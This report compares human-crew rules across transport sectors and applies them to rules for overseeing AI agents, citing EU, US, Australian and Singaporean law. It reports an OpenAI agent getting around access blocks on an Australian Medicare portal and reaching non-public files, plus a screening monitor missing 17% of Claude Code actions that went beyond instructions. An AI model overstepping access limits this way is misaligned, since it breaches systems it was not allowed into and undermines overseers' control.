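An airliner cannot stop in flight, and many people can die in one accident. It also spreads each pilot's wage over many passengers. A small charter aircraft cannot stop either, but far fewer people can die in one accident. A truck can park itself and carries only one load, so paying someone to sit in it without driving is expensive for the safety gained. The BUILD America 250 Act would still require a person on board when the load is dangerous or the passengers are children. Metros carry less risk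 because their track is closed, and the proposed drone rules become stricter over crowds.

The principle even covers a cargo jet with no passengers, because people on the ground are at risk. When a UPS cargo jet crashed after take-off from Louisville in November 2025, more people died on the ground than in the aircraft. The principle also covers a conductor on a train full of chlorine, who would have work to do after a derailment.

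Differences in risk mostly justify the large differences between sectors. They can justify requiring two pilots in an airliner, allowing a truck proven safe to run with nobody aboard, and letting one person oversee several small drones.

### What risk cannot explain

Risk does not explain why a large railroad needs two people on a train of grain or coal while a truck carrying the same cargo may need nobody. Rail has fewer deaths per ton-mile than trucking, the cargo is unlikely to cause a disaster, and on the assumptions used here, a second person costs far more per death avoided than the value the department assigns to a life. The rule is affordable because it adds little to the cost of shipping each container, but that is not evidence that it saves lives.

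The size of the railroad is another weak proxy for risk. A short line can start some one-person operations by notifying the FRA, while a large railroad needs approval for any. Short lines do tend to run slower, shorter trains, which reduces risk. But positive train control is concentrated on the large railroads' main lines, so the railroads that can more easily use one-person crews often run on track where no automatic system would catch an engineer's mistake. A rule based on speed, cargo, route and equipment would match the risk more closely. The exception for short lines that already carried hazardous materials with one person has even less to do with risk, though a railroad with two years' experience may have learned something from it.

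Requiring more pilots as the number of seats rises makes sense if the aim is to limit the number of deaths in one accident, but not if every passenger deserves the same protection. A passenger on a charter flight with one pilot already faces a higher risk than one on an airliner. The NTSB (2024) examined more than 500 accidents from 2010 to 2022 among charter, commuter, air-ambulance and similar operators and found safety weaknesses across that part of the industry.

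The sectors also differ in how regulators treat missing evidence. Short lines and foreign railways have run trains with one person for years, yet a large US railroad must prove equal safety before it may do so. Driverless trucks have driven far too few miles to show how often they would be involved in a fatal crash, but Texas lets them run once a company has made the required statements about its vehicles. The greater uncertainty about trucks would normally be a reason for more caution, yet they face the looser rule.

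## Law, labour and history as explanations

Risk alone can't explain why a coal train needs two people while a driverless coal truck may need nobody. Five other explanations each make a prediction:

- People stay where firms need approval first, and leave where the law allows whatever it does not forbid.
- A rule keeps whatever crew the sector already uses.
- People stay where the workers are well organised.
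- A rule follows a disaster in the same sector.
- People stay until the law makes someone else answerable for accidents.

Little political-science or legal research tests such explanations across transport sectors. Most commentary covers only one sector. The Yale Journal on Regulation, for instance, discussed the 2026 crew-size ruling as a case about how agencies may change their position. The closest legal study is probably *Humans in the Loop* (2023) by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, which draws on the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. It lists nine roles a human can play in an automated system, including correcting errors, taking responsibility, slowing a process down and keeping a job. It argues that lawmakers should decide which of these roles they want before they require a human, but it doesn't try to explain why crew numbers differ.

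Nine cases are too few to separate the causes statistically, so the table only shows whether each prediction matches what happened.

| Case | Starting point in law | Existing crew | Organised labour | Disaster | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US freight railroads: two people | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Driverless trucks in Texas: nobody | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US airliners: two pilots | Yes | Now, but not in 1981 | Now, but not in 1981 | No | Partly |
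| Proposed US drone rules: one person for several | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New driverless metros: nobody | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Line 1: nobody | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New York subway: usually two people | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Rio Tinto's ore trains: nobody | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| EHang's air taxi: nobody on board | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

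### The starting point in law

This explanation fits the two cases people compare most often. Airlines need approval to change their crews and still have two pilots, while no federal law stopped a company from running a truck without a driver.

Even for trucks, the law was less permissive than it looked. AVIA, the self-driving industry's trade association, wrote in its *BUILD America 250 Letter* that the rule on warning triangles "presupposes a driver in the cab". An old rule can therefore require a person even if nobody decided that it should.

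Freight trains contradict the prediction. Before 2024, no federal regulation set a minimum crew, yet the large railroads kept two people on their main-line trains. Rio Tinto and EHang also contradict it, since both needed a regulator's approval to operate without people on board and got it. Under an approval-first system, a regulator can require people on board, but it can also allow operation without them, as China's regulator did while the country was promoting its drone industry.

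When data are scarce, the burden of proof matters more than the formal starting point. The FRA dropped its proposal for two-person train crews in 2019 and adopted a rule in 2024 on much the same evidence, which does not prove either side's case. The large railroads still argue that the agency has no data showing smaller crews to be unsafe, and they call its approval process "illusory", according to FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule*.

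The Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule and left the choice largely to the agency. An agency can shift the burden of proof without new facts, so the burden explains the outcome of a decision but not why the agency shifted it.

### The crew already in place

Many human-presence rules match what companies were already doing. The Crew Size Rule requires two-person crews on railroads that already used them, and it lets short lines continue one-person operations that were at least two years old. New York's latest subway bill also exempts the trains that already run without a conductor.

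Such a rule is politically attractive because it puts nobody out of work and adds nothing to this year's payroll. Its cost is the savings that companies would have made later. A 2016 analysis for the railroads by the consultancy Oliver Wyman estimated these savings at $264.7 million over the first ten years of a gradual change to one-person crews. At the pay and benefits that large railroads now report, $26 million a year would cover fewer than 200 crew members, out of tens of thousands. The number of jobs lost would be higher if the estimate already subtracts the cost of new equipment and ground staff. Either way, the railroads' own figure suggests a slow change and a much smaller cost than the "billions" cited by opponents of the wider rail safety bill.

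The railroads' trade association also told FreightWaves that its members would probably station mobile staff in some remote areas and keep two people on some trains carrying hazardous materials. That plan is closer to a risk-based rule than either the current federal rule or its repeal.

Existing practice does not explain what happened with trucks, since every truck had a driver and the US federal government never made that a requirement. It also did not stop airlines from dropping the flight engineer, Paris from converting a line that had drivers to driverless operation, or Rio Tinto from removing the only person on its trains. Existing practice is better at explaining how many people a regulator requires once it has decided to write a rule. A US crew rule written in the 1960s might well have required five people on a freight train.

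### Organised labour

Unions represent more than 80% of all employees at the largest US railroads, and nearly all the engineers and conductors. Pilots have unions at the four biggest US passenger airlines and at FedEx and UPS. The regional airline SkyWest is the main exception among large employers. Only about one in ten US truck drivers belongs to a union, which is close to the average for all American workers. There is no reliable figure for drone operators because the occupation is too new, and no union has organised them on any scale.

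The rules follow the same order. They require two people on trains and airliners, allow some trucks to run with no one aboard, and let one supervisor oversee several drones. But railroads and airlines also have a few large employers and a long history of federal regulation, either of which could make a crew rule easier to write and enforce. Trucking had much stronger unions before Congress deregulated it in 1980 and thousands of small, non-union companies entered the market.

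Comparing one union's results in two sectors removes some of these doubts. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET) is part of the Teamsters. In 2026 the Teamsters' rail members persuaded a House committee to back two-person train crews, while the union failed to get a permanent law requiring human operators in heavy trucks past California's governor. Both efforts had the same national leadership and the same aim. One difference is that the rail members work for a handful of companies that have to negotiate with them, whereas most trucking companies have no union. Another is that the governor who vetoed the truck bills leads a state with a large technology industry.

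Presidential politics also mattered, but party alone cannot explain why officials under the same president took opposite positions on nearly the same evidence. Donald Trump's first administration withdrew the crew proposal in 2019. In April 2025, early in his second term, the Department of Transportation asked for suggestions of rules to cut, and the large railroads nominated the crew rule. The department kept the rule and defended it in court.

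The union BLET's own account emphasises lobbying. It says the Railway Safety Act had been stuck for three years when BLET president Mark Wallace met Vice President JD Vance, who had sponsored an earlier version as a senator from Ohio, in August 2025. The Senate and House versions returned in early 2026. The House committee's leaders left the measure out of the draft transport bill they released on 17 May, and that week Trump asked all Republicans on the committee to vote to add it. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reported that Trump was seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections.

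The amendment got 54 votes and the committee has only 31 Democrats, so at least 23 Republicans must have voted for it. Ten Republicans and one independent voted no. Roll Call's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee* (2026) reports that three of those ten Republicans were retiring and five had already won their primaries. That pattern would fit a fear of opposing the president before a primary, but the numbers are small and the Republicans who voted yes may have been in a similar position. The railroads blamed the unions for their defeat. The union had every reason to repeat that claim, which is better evidence that both sides saw the vote as a test of union strength than of what changed each member's mind.

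After the August court ruling, BLET said the Trump administration "deserves full credit" for defending the rule. The union also wants more than a second person. In the same statement, Wallace distinguished "protecting a number" from protecting the professionals who do the work, and asked Congress to require a certified engineer and a certified conductor. The requirement has a safety rationale, since the two jobs need different training, but it would also stop a railroad from filling the second seat with a cheaper employee from another craft.

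Unions have clearly failed to save some jobs from automation. The pilots' union could not save the flight engineer's job, and the Paris metro removed drivers from Line 1 even though its workforce is heavily unionised. The operator moved those drivers to other work, which gave them less reason to fight the change. New metro lines that open without drivers avoid this conflict because they have no drivers to defend the job.

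### Disasters

After a transport disaster, regulators tend to propose crew rules only for the kind of vehicle involved. US federal attention to one-person train crews "spiked" after the Lac-Mégantic derailment in Canada, according to the Eleventh Circuit opinion published by FindLaw, and the FRA acted the next month. The response did not extend to trucks, although they also carry crude oil. After a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane in 2015, European regulators recommended keeping two people in an airliner's cockpit at all times. They let airlines relax this the following year, and nobody proposed the same for trains.

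Lawmakers can extend a rule prompted by accidents in one sector to others that share the same cause. In 1987 a freight crew that had used marijuana caused a collision near Chase, Maryland, that killed 16 people, and in 1991 a drunk subway driver derailed a train in New York. Congress then required drug and alcohol testing for safety-critical workers in aviation, trucking and public transport as well as on railroads. The danger of a drunk train driver has an obvious parallel in a drunk pilot. Lessons about train conductors are harder to apply to trucks, where the conductor's jobs have no close equivalent.

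A disaster also doesn't determine the remedy. In September 2008 a commuter-train engineer near Chatsworth, California, ran a red signal while texting, and 25 people died. The next month Congress ordered railroads to install positive train control, adding automation rather than people.

The demand for two-person train crews predates the East Palestine derailment. It had been a union priority for years, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Live Coverage of the T&I Mark-up of BUILD America 250*, and the FRA had proposed its crew rule about six months before the accident. Sam Graves, the Republican who chaired the House committee, pointed out that three people had been in the cab at East Palestine. The derailment led to a popular bill that included the crew requirement, but by May 2026, more than three years later, Congress had passed no rail safety law in response, as the Office of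 Congressman Chris Deluzio noted.

The lack of strict rules for drones and driverless trucks supports this explanation only weakly, since neither has had a disaster and both are new. Truck crashes kill thousands of people a year, but mostly one or two at a time, so legislatures rarely have a single event to respond to. The response to a driverless truck crash that killed dozens of people would be a much better test.

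### Accountability and the moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the nearest human protects the system's reputation and sometimes its maker. Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, where public discussion focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how the automation had left them in control of a failing aircraft.

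The criminal case over the Uber crash in Tempe followed this pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The blame was justified, because she had been watching her phone, but no one at Uber faced charges for the company's own failures.

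After the Lac-Mégantic train disaster, prosecutors charged the people closest to the train, the engineer and two other employees, with criminal negligence causing 47 deaths. A jury acquitted all three in 2018. The engineer separately admitted breaking railway safety law in handling the brakes.

Accountability partly explains crew rules. Lawmakers find it easier to remove a person once they have made someone else responsible for the machine. Texas treats the owner of the automated system as the operator, the proposed drone rules make the company responsible, and a metro's operator is responsible for its trains. US aviation law still makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, and it has no equivalent provision for an airliner without one.

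The need to hold someone responsible requires only one person, so it cannot explain rules that also require a conductor or a co-pilot. Railroads already pay for the harm their trains do, whatever the size of the crew. Naming a new responsible party may also be a consequence of removing the driver rather than a cause, because a legislature that has already decided to allow driverless trucks has to specify who gets the traffic ticket.

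The crumple zone idea is more useful as a warning about weak human-presence rules than as an explanation of their origins. A drone coordinator watching 20 aircraft, or a remote assistant who confirms a route from one camera view, could be blamed for a failure that better design or more staff would have prevented. Making the company legally responsible protects that person from some lawsuits, but not from dismissal or prosecution.

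### One committee, two answers

The BUILD America 250 Act is the clearest test because one House committee approved a bill that would require two people on a train but none in most driverless trucks. Differences between agencies, courts or years therefore can't explain the contrast.

The details about trains come from *Amendment Offered by Mr. Nehls of Texas* (Nehls, 2026), a draft dated the day before the vote; Nehls offered a later revision. The details about trucks come from *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Despite that title, only the committee had passed the bill.

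| | Freight trains of the largest railroads | Level 4 and 5 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cargo | A certified engineer and a certified conductor | Nobody on board |
| Dangerous cargo | The same two people, with fewer exceptions | One operator on board |
| Way to use fewer people | Ask the department for a waiver | Show through a safety case that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver |
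| Staff elsewhere | No provision for replacing a crew member remotely | Must be in the United States; time spent monitoring counts as driving time |

The train provision has exceptions for lightly used or slow track, for locomotives that help a stranded train, and for one-person operations that began at least a year before the law. None would cover a train of 7,500 feet or more, or a "high-hazard" train, such as one with 20 tank cars of flammable liquid or a single tank car of a substance poisonous to inhale. The exception for existing operations would preserve little, because the large railroads run their main-line trains with at least two people.

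Under the draft, the burden of proof depends on whether a railroad already runs a one-person service. A railroad that wanted to start one would have to ask for a waiver, while a railroad that already had one could keep it unless the department found it less safe than a two-person crew. Truck makers would also have to supply evidence, but they would certify their own vehicles against a federal standard, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. They would therefore not have to wait for a regulator to agree before going ahead.

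Waivers could be easier to get than the FRA's current special approvals. The law the draft refers to lets the department grant a waiver that is in the public interest and "consistent with railroad safety", the vaguer test that the FRA abandoned in favour of "as safe or safer". But the FRA must currently approve a railroad that passes its test, while the department would have discretion over waivers.

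In FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*, Ian Jefferies, who heads the Association of American Railroads, said it was "nothing more than hypocrisy" for Congress to write a framework for autonomous trucks but "lock yesterday's operating models into federal law" for railroads. He added that 2025 had been the safest year on record by several measures, including derailments and employee injuries. The railroads' position is consistent, since they want performance tests for both trucks and trains. Graves was also consistent, since he supported the truck framework and opposed the crew requirement.

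The unions can also claim to be consistent, because the Teamsters want a person in the truck too. In defending the train rule, BLET stresses the separate duties of the engineer and conductor, and the IAM Union blames cost-cutting, understaffing and longer trains for making railroads less safe. Freight trains also have nothing like a level 4 driving system today, so the bill does not treat equally automated machines differently.

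That last point is a better argument for keeping the present crew than for passing the bill. Under the truck provisions, an automated truck can qualify if it performs well enough. The train provision would require two named jobs by law however good the technology became, and any change would need a waiver. The number of dangerous loads doesn't explain this difference either. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, Seth Moulton, a Democrat on the committee, pointed out during the debate that hazardous-material incidents are much more common on highways than on railways.

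Organised labour explains much of how the crew requirement got into the bill. The committee's leaders had left it out, and union lobbying and the president's endorsement put it back. Labour's influence explains less of the other votes that night. Jesús García, an Illinois Democrat, proposed requiring a human operator for ten years on automated transit vehicles and coaches that carry more than eight passengers. His amendment failed on a voice vote, even though many transit workers have unions. Another member offered, then withdrew, an amendment asking the truck advisory committee to consider effects on jobs. But the committee voted 46 to 18 against repealing long-standing job protections for transit workers, which the proposal's sponsor said were preventing automation.

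Unlike transit and truck drivers, train crews had strong unions, an existing two-person crew, a recent disaster to point to and the president's support at the same time. Transit drivers had strong unions and existing jobs, but not a recent disaster or the president's support. Truck drivers had little beyond their existing jobs.

The bill does offer truck drivers retraining money and give labour seats on the advisory committee, and it would keep remote jobs in the United States. It also does not go as far as the industry's first proposal, a bill by Rep. Vince Fong (2025) that would have directly allowed level 4 and 5 trucks to cross state lines with no human driver, on board or remote. The committee's version instead extends the Secretary of Transportation's existing power to review and block state truck-safety laws, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *BUILD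 America 250 Section by Section*. California's permit stages might therefore survive until a Secretary acted against them.

The bargain may not last. Davis estimated that up to a third of the committee's seats could change hands in January 2027. Graves is retiring, and his likely successor, Rick Larsen, supported the crew requirement.

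## Rules for AI agents and what the transport cases predict

Few laws mention AI agents by name. Whether a person has to watch an agent or approve its actions usually depends on the task. For example, an insurer that uses an agent may need a doctor to decide before refusing a treatment, but may let the same software order office chairs without anyone's approval.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

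The EU AI Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, including recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them during use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of July 2026. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
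- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state"

The last item resembles the minimal risk condition for driverless vehicles. Otherwise, Article 14 is much less specific than most transport rules. It does not specify where the overseer must be, what licence they need or how many systems they may watch at once, and requires only that oversight match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

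Article 14 specifies how many people must check a system's output for only one use, remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The two may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator, according to a recital to the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

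The second check helps most if the two people make different mistakes. If each independently misses one false match in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if a blurred photograph leads them to make the same mistake, the second check adds almost nothing. EU or national law can also exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are likely to be among the main users, from the two-person requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

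The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them because the technical standards were not ready. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

An agent's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox, complex and agentic systems are assessed as a whole. High-risk systems must have human oversight, but having it does not stop a system from being classed as high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that writes code for a shop's website would not. The Commission calls its regulatory views on agents "only preliminary". It adds that a model's autonomy and use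 of tools can help determine whether the model poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer.

### Decisions about individuals

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to some agents. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

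A company cannot always avoid Article 22 by placing an employee at the end of an automated process. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber over drivers whose accounts it had closed for suspected fraud, because its staff had played little more than a symbolic part in the decisions. Later that year, the EU's highest court held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily.

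Rules from California's privacy regulator, in force since January 2026, cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business must tell people about the technology and usually let them opt out, but it can often offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of an opt-out. Businesses that already use automated decision technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

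The technology falls outside these rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. California thus gives companies a reason to use human reviewers without requiring them to. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a union-backed bill that would have forbidden employers to rely solely on software when they discipline or dismiss workers. He had already vetoed two bills requiring human operators in heavy trucks.

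Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, deals with agents directly but is voluntary. It advises organisations to limit each agent's access to tools and data and to decide in advance which actions, such as hard-to-reverse ones, need a person's approval. It also warns about automation bias and recommends checking whether human oversight works in practice.

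### Contracts, trading and medicine

US contract law accepted unattended software long before modern AI. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that 49 states have adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. A federal law of 2000 has a similar provision, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The drafters had simple ordering programs in mind. That condition would be much harder to apply to an agent that misunderstands a vague instruction and buys the wrong thing.

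Financial regulators chose automatic limits over having a person check each trade. Since 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers with direct access to a market to run controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that look like errors. People set the limits and review them regularly, but software applies them to each order.

The first enforcement case showed why a human monitor would be too slow. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC faulted the firm for lacking adequate automatic controls.

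Health law relies more on professionals. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. An insurer's software may still approve care by itself. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025 but lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative and supporting work.

Utah has tested the opposite approach, letting an AI renew prescriptions by itself. In January 2026 it announced an agreement with the start-up Doctronic that covers about 190 common drugs but excludes pain medicines, drugs for attention disorders and injections. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could issue more without them. The head of the American Medical Association warned that AI without input from physicians poses serious risks to patients. Renewing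 a drug that a doctor has already prescribed is a much narrower task than diagnosing a new patient.

### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people are bad at this oversight, since they often accept poor advice from an algorithm and override good advice. He also argues that the policies can do harm, because a human reviewer makes a flawed system look safe and takes the blame when it fails. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that the proposed human oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

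In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price ask lawmakers to decide what a human is for before requiring one. They also warn against assuming that a human and a machine together will combine the strengths of both. The pair can fail in new ways, for instance when the machine hands over a problem too late. A reviewer who is there to correct errors needs time, information and the power to change the result, while one who is there to treat people with dignity has to listen to them. Article 14 is mostly about correcting errors, but the GDPR's right to contest a decision also serves dignity, so a reviewer suited to one law might not satisfy the other.

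The best reply to Green comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had other information about each family to check the score against.

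Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better. Human review may therefore become less useful as AI improves, at least if its only purpose is accuracy.

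Most evidence about AI agents comes from computer work. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Users therefore rarely changed what the agent did, but they weren't necessarily careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

In February 2026 Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of their sessions, while users with long experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns rather than 5%. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is closer to a remote assistant's role than a driver's.

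Better displays may not be enough for people to oversee agents reliably. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) tested a new way of showing people what a computer-using agent had done. The new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve the accuracy of their final judgements.

### Six predictions

The transport cases suggest six predictions about human involvement in agents' work. Each describes a tendency, so a single exception would not refute it.

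| Prediction | Basis in transport | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human sign-off survives where a licensed profession does the task | Pilots and train crews kept their places | Many states let AI diagnose patients or prescribe new drugs alone, despite doctors' opposition |
| 2. Agents run unattended where the law is silent | No federal law stopped driverless trucks | Companies keep approving reliable agents' actions one by one, with no law requiring it |
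| 3. New rules follow incidents in the same sector | Lac-Mégantic led to crew proposals for trains, not trucks | Most new rules come without an incident, or cover sectors that had none |
| 4. Supervision ratios replace presence | One person may oversee several drones or trucks | Regulators mostly require a person for each agent or each action |
| 5. Children and hazardous uses keep a human longest | The House transport bill keeps an operator on trucks with dangerous loads | Lawmakers remove people from these uses before ordinary ones |
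| 6. Whoever bears the burden of proof usually loses | Thin evidence counted against one-person trains and airliners with fewer pilots | Applicants often win approval without evidence of equal safety |

### Licensed professions

The California and Illinois health laws support the first prediction. Utah's test counts only partly against it, because the state used doctors for the first renewals and limited the AI to a low-risk task. California's permit stages for driverless trucks work similarly.

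A licence alone gives a worker little protection from automation. Truck drivers need a licence, as doctors do, but Texas lets trucks run without drivers. Doctors also have influential associations, and physicians often sit on the boards that license them. If this influence matters more than the licence, human sign-off should last longer in medicine than in licensed occupations with weaker organisations.

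A professional's signature also does not guarantee a careful check. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had been trained to use AI. Doctors whose AI advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases averaged about 73% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice was correct. A law that requires a clinician to make the decision may therefore preserve the clinician's role without preventing many of the AI's mistakes.

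### Where the law is silent

Coding is the clearest case for the second prediction. No general law requires anyone to review the code an agent writes for an ordinary business, and experienced users increasingly let the agent continue without approval. Contract law supports the prediction less directly, because it expressly permits unattended software instead of leaving it unaddressed.

Other figures from Anthropic's February study suggest the opposite. Among actions that agents took through its service for software developers, 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Companies may keep a person involved because they fear lawsuits or lost data, as PACCAR did when it asked for an observer in Aurora's trucks. Large US railroads also kept two people on their trains when no federal rule required it. The prediction holds only where the law doesn't require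 a person, the agents are reliable, and the person's time is expensive.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia offers an early test of the third prediction. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website, and reached non-public files. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, learned of the breach only on 10 September, when it received an email from OpenAI, according to White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*. OpenAI had sent the email to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

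The direct harm was small because the agent obtained no personal details and the files held aggregated data that the government has since made public. The official inquiry, PM&amp;C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, focused more on how unprepared the government had been. The government's procedures worked for malicious cyberattacks but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. The inquiry also found OpenAI's disclosure too slow and badly handled.

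On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the inquiry's recommendations and announced six duties for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists them. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
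- report cybersecurity incidents to the government
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards change

A new regulator could impose heavy penalties. The government had not set the size of the fines or a date for introducing the bill when it announced the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expected legislation in early 2027.

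The breach clearly influenced the content of the plan. OpenAI had taken almost three months to report it, and the government proposed mandatory rapid reporting. But the government had already announced national AI standards in July, before it knew about the breach, with plans covering creative work and data centres (Gupta, 2026, *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules*). The breach therefore strengthened an existing programme, much as the East Palestine derailment gave new support to an older demand for two-person train crews.

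The plan also extends well beyond the sector where the incident happened. It would cover developers whose agents never handle health data, because the government attributed the problem to the model and its maker rather than to health statistics. A transport regulator usually controls one kind of vehicle, but the same AI model can work in almost any industry. "Same kind of developer" therefore describes how this incident spread better than "same sector" does.

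None of the six duties requires a person to watch or approve an agent's actions. The breach happened during training, when a developer may run far more tasks than its staff could follow, so requiring users to approve each step would probably not have helped. The inquiry suggested making companies answerable instead. One option, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), was a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. Texas law on driverless trucks takes a similar approach.

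### One person and many agents

Arithmetic favours the fourth prediction. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one, checking an hour's actions would take 67 minutes, so one person could not keep up with one agent. If the agent refers only two actions an hour and each takes three minutes to review, one person could handle five agents and be busy half the time.

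The safety of the second arrangement depends on which actions reach the person. In 2026 Anthropic introduced a feature in which another AI model screens Claude Code's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In a test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the screening model missed 17%. A person who sees only the actions referred to them cannot correct the ones the screening model misses.

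No major AI law sets a number of agents per person. Article 14 would let an employer choose the number, as long as oversight remained effective. Securities rules come closer to the prediction, since they let a small team supervise a very large number of trades within automatic limits. The EU, by contrast, requires two people to check each biometric match. Such a match could lead to someone's arrest, so people may continue to review decisions like this individually even if ratios become normal for routine work.

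### Children and dangerous uses

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The EU classes AI used as a safety component in managing electricity, gas and water supplies as high-risk, and will require human oversight of it when the rules take effect.

The evidence on children is weaker. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors to take a break and that they are talking to AI, at least every three hours. The companies must also have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, but the law does not require an adult to watch the conversations. A chatbot creates no physical task like leading children off a school bus. Lawmakers may therefore protect children from agents mainly through age limits and content restrictions,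 in which case only the part of the prediction about hazardous uses would hold.

### The burden of proof

European law puts the burden on developers of high-risk AI to show that their systems comply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Under the sixth prediction, developers of such agents should lose if regulators enforce the rules strictly from December 2027.

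So far, however, developers have gained from the lack of proof. When the standards for demonstrating compliance were late, EU lawmakers postponed the rules and let companies continue. Companies have to prove compliance only once a rule requiring it takes effect, and lawmakers can change a rule that too many companies would fail. Driverless-truck companies likewise won their exemption from warning triangles without settling the main safety question.

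Utah's test fits the prediction better. Doctronic had to build a record under doctors' review before its AI could act alone. But 250 renewals would reveal only common mistakes. Even if the doctors found no serious error in a class of drug, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about one in 83. Like Australia's approval of driverless ore trains, the test shows that an applicant can win approval when the regulator lets it gather evidence under supervision. The prediction is strongest where the rule prevents the applicant from collecting the evidence, as with one-person trains on large US railroads.

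### Where the analogy with transport fails

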